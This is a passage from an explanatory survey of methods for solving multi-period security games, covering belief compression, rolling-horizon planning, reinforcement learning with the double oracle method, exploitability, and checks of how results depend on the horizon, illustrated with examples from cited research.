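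Discounting makes later errors matter less, so the gap allowed between the bounds grows with depth and each search has to look only a limited distance ahead. If the bounds never differ by more than 10, the tolerance is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no search goes deeper than 44 periods. Without discounting there is no such limit. For undiscounted games, *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* solves a series of games cut off at a fixed depth and gives a bound on the depth needed for a chosen precision.

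The number of states is still a problem. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which an intruder spreads through a computer network while the defender moves a decoy to catch him. She doesn't know which machines he controls, so her belief covers every set he might control. A network of 10 machines has 257 possible states, and one of 30 has about 268 million.

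One method replaces the defender's belief about which combination of machines is infected with the probability that each machine is infected, so a network of 30 machines needs only 30 numbers. This loses information about which machines are infected together. If two machines each have a 50% chance of infection, for example, the summary is the same whether they are always both infected or both clean, or exactly one is always infected. The calculation therefore lets the attacker choose whichever belief fits the summary and is worst for the defender, so it never overstates the value of the game to her. In experiments, the method handled much larger networks and lost less than 1% in quality.

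The one-sided approach also becomes harder if the defender can see the attacker's moves. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021) show in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that linear programming can still solve a single stage with public moves. With several stages, a public move can reveal private information that the opponent uses later, as in the game with one valuable site. Horák and Bosanský extend the theory in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* to games in which both sides lack information but each can work out the other's beliefs. Their algorithm approximates the value of games with hundreds of states.

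### Planning a few periods at a time

When a game is too long to solve, a player can plan a few periods ahead, carry out the first step or two, and then plan again from the new state. This is called a rolling or receding horizon. In the attrition game with 20 assets, a defender who looks three periods ahead has to consider 233 combinations of state and period at the start, however long the game lasts.

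The window may be too short to include the benefits that make an action worthwhile. A defender who always looks two periods ahead never buys the barrier from the first section, even in a twenty-period game, and loses 200 in total. If she looks three periods ahead, she buys it at once and loses 130. Estimating the value of each state at the end of the window can correct this, but only if the estimate is good.

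The opponent may also look further ahead. *Cluster Forming of Multiagent Systems in Rolling Horizon Games with Non-uniform Horizons* (Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who jams the links between communicating devices. Each device repeatedly moves its number towards its neighbours' numbers, so they all end up agreeing unless the attacker keeps some of them disconnected. The defender can restore a link after ordinary jamming but not after strong jamming, and she wastes energy if she tries to restore a link that is strongly jammed or not jammed at all.

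In one example, three devices stand in a line. The attacker uses 1 unit of energy per step to jam one link, or 2 for strong jamming. He receives 1.5 units per step, so he can't use strong jamming all the time. If both sides look two steps ahead and replan every two steps, the devices reach agreement. If the attacker looks three steps ahead and replans at every step, the devices end up in two groups.

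The attacker gains because he can replan halfway through the defender's two-step plan, when she can no longer change it. He can then cancel the attack whose damage she was about to repair, or switch to strong jamming. The example changes his look-ahead and his replanning together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Nugraha and colleagues also prove that when the players care only about how far apart the devices' numbers are, a defender who replans at every step never wastes energy, however far ahead the attacker looks. He can then keep the numbers apart only if he has enough energy to jam strongly all the time. The same holds if she looks at least as far ahead as he does and replans whenever he does. Replanning often can therefore make up for not looking as far ahead, at least in this game.

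In *Hierarchical Defense in Leader-Defender-Attacker Games*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a receding horizon to a game with three moving agents. A leader tries to reach a destination, an attacker tries to catch the leader, and a defender tries to intercept the attacker while staying near the leader. The researchers look for a nested equilibrium in which the leader moves before the defender and anticipates the defender's response, while the attacker's plan is a best reply to both of theirs.

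In their model, the agents' motion is linear and their costs are quadratic, so each continuation value is a quadratic function of positions and speeds. The computer can store it as a few matrices instead of a list of states, which makes a longer window cheap. At each step of a tenth of a second, it solves the game over the window, carries out the first move and starts again. Guo and colleagues tried several window lengths from the same 50 random starting positions:

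| Steps planned ahead | Leader arrives | Defender intercepts | Attacker catches leader | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 46 |
| 5 | 16 | 23 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 0 |
| 15 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 14 | 13 | 23 | 0 |
| 25 or 30 | 15 | 12 | 23 | 0 |

A modeller who used a planning window of only five steps would conclude that the protected pair usually wins, since it does so in 39 of 50 cases. With 15 or more steps, it wins only about half the time. All three agents use the same window, so these figures measure the effect of everyone planning further ahead, not the advantage of planning further ahead than an opponent. The win totals stop changing at 25 steps, but individual paths may still differ.

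With a five-step window, the nested equilibrium lowered the leader's cost and raised the attacker's in all 50 cases, compared with a version in which the leader doesn't anticipate the defender's response. But each plan counts costs over the whole window, while the real contest stops at the first capture, interception or arrival. Guo and colleagues leave guarantees for repeated replanning to future work.

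### Reinforcement learning

Most of these methods require the rules and payoffs in mathematical form. For a realistic computer network, analysts may have only a simulator that plays one attack plan against one defence plan. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, can learn from such a simulator.

Once one side commits to a plan, the other faces a decision problem with no strategic opponent, which reinforcement learning can tackle. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) uses this to model attackers who feed false data to traffic systems. It combines reinforcement learning with the double oracle method, which starts with a few plans for each side, finds an equilibrium among them, adds each side's best reply to that equilibrium and repeats. In the game with two doors, suppose each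 side starts with only the left door. The attacker's best reply is the right door, and once he uses it, the defender adds the right door too. In the new equilibrium, each side tosses a coin to choose a door, and neither can find a better reply.

If the best replies are exact, the method converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full zero-sum game. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) points out that finding an exact best reply in a large network game is intractable, so its programs learn approximate ones. A better reply may therefore still exist even if training finds no improvement.

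One difficulty is the number of possible actions. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulator of network attack and defence, a player can act on any subset of the devices, so a network of 20 devices gives about a million choices at every step. The paper's method learns to estimate how good an action is and uses the estimates to guide a search through the combinations.

Proving what form the best plan takes can also shrink the search. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) models a defender who keeps changing her system to disrupt attackers, and proves that her best action depends on whether her belief about the system's state is above or below a threshold. With two actions and beliefs in steps of 0.01, this cuts the search from about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible plans to 102 thresholds.

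Researchers measure how close a result is to equilibrium by its exploitability, the most that either side could gain by changing only its own plan. An exact equilibrium has an exploitability of 0. If the defender guards the left of two doors 60% of the time and the attacker picks either door with equal probability, the attacker could raise his success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 by always choosing the right door, so the exploitability is 0.1.

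Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, found a way to reduce the number of simulations. The double oracle method needs a payoff for every pair of plans, and each payoff takes several runs of the simulator. Their method simulates the pairs that seem to matter most for the equilibrium and predicts the rest with a model trained on earlier results. They tested it on a one-round Blotto game with five soldiers and three battlefields:

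| Method | Simulator runs | Exploitability, as a share of the payoff range |
|---|---|---|
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 256 | 0.082 |
| Best rival method | 256 | 0.222 |
| Pairs chosen at random | 256 | 0.293 |
| Every pair simulated | 784 | 0.045 |

Lanier and colleagues also prove that errors in the predicted payoffs can't affect either side's regret if the analyst has simulated every pair that includes at least one plan from the equilibrium. With 21 plans per side, that requires simulating only 80 of the 441 pairs if each side mixes two plans in equilibrium, but 360 if each mixes twelve, as in the Blotto game.

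The true equilibrium of the Blotto game could be calculated, but those of the multi-stage network games could not. For CyGym and a new simulator of a network of AI agents, exploitability was measured only within a fixed set of six or seven plans per side. Low exploitability therefore means that no plan in the set does much better, but a plan outside it still might.

Training against a fixed opponent also doesn't prepare a defender for an attacker who manipulates her learning. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who knows the defender's learning rule. He can treat her current estimates as part of the state and plan how to steer them, much as the generalist misled the defender with two sites.

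### Testing an arbitrary horizon

Modellers often choose the number of periods for convenience. They can check whether that choice matters by solving a longer version of the game and seeing whether the first-period decision changes. The total payoff usually changes with the length, but a player only has to make the first decision before solving the game again.

For the barrier, the recommended strategy is the same for any horizon of three or more periods. For the defence that loses a tenth of its strength each period, the modeller needs at least eight periods. If the defence never wears out, the recommended first purchase keeps changing however long the horizon is, so the modeller has to justify the chosen length or let the game end at a random time.

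Adding one period to the game doesn't always show whether the first-period decision has settled. The terrorist discussed earlier, whose attacks grow more valuable over time and who has to stay quiet for two periods after each one, attacks in the first period if the game lasts 4, 7 or 10 periods, but not if it lasts 5, 6, 8 or 9. A modeller who compared only the 5- and 6-period games would wrongly think the decision had settled, so it is safer to try several lengths in a row.

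The modeller can also vary what the intruder gets after the last period if he hasn't yet broken in. In the game with one scan and a 0.9 chance of continuing, suppose he gets either nothing or the most he possibly could. If the cut-off comes after five periods, he should break in during the first period with probability 0.25 if he gets nothing afterwards and 0.23 if he gets the maximum. If it comes after ten, the probability is 0.24 in both cases, so nothing that could happen after the tenth period would noticeably change his first move.
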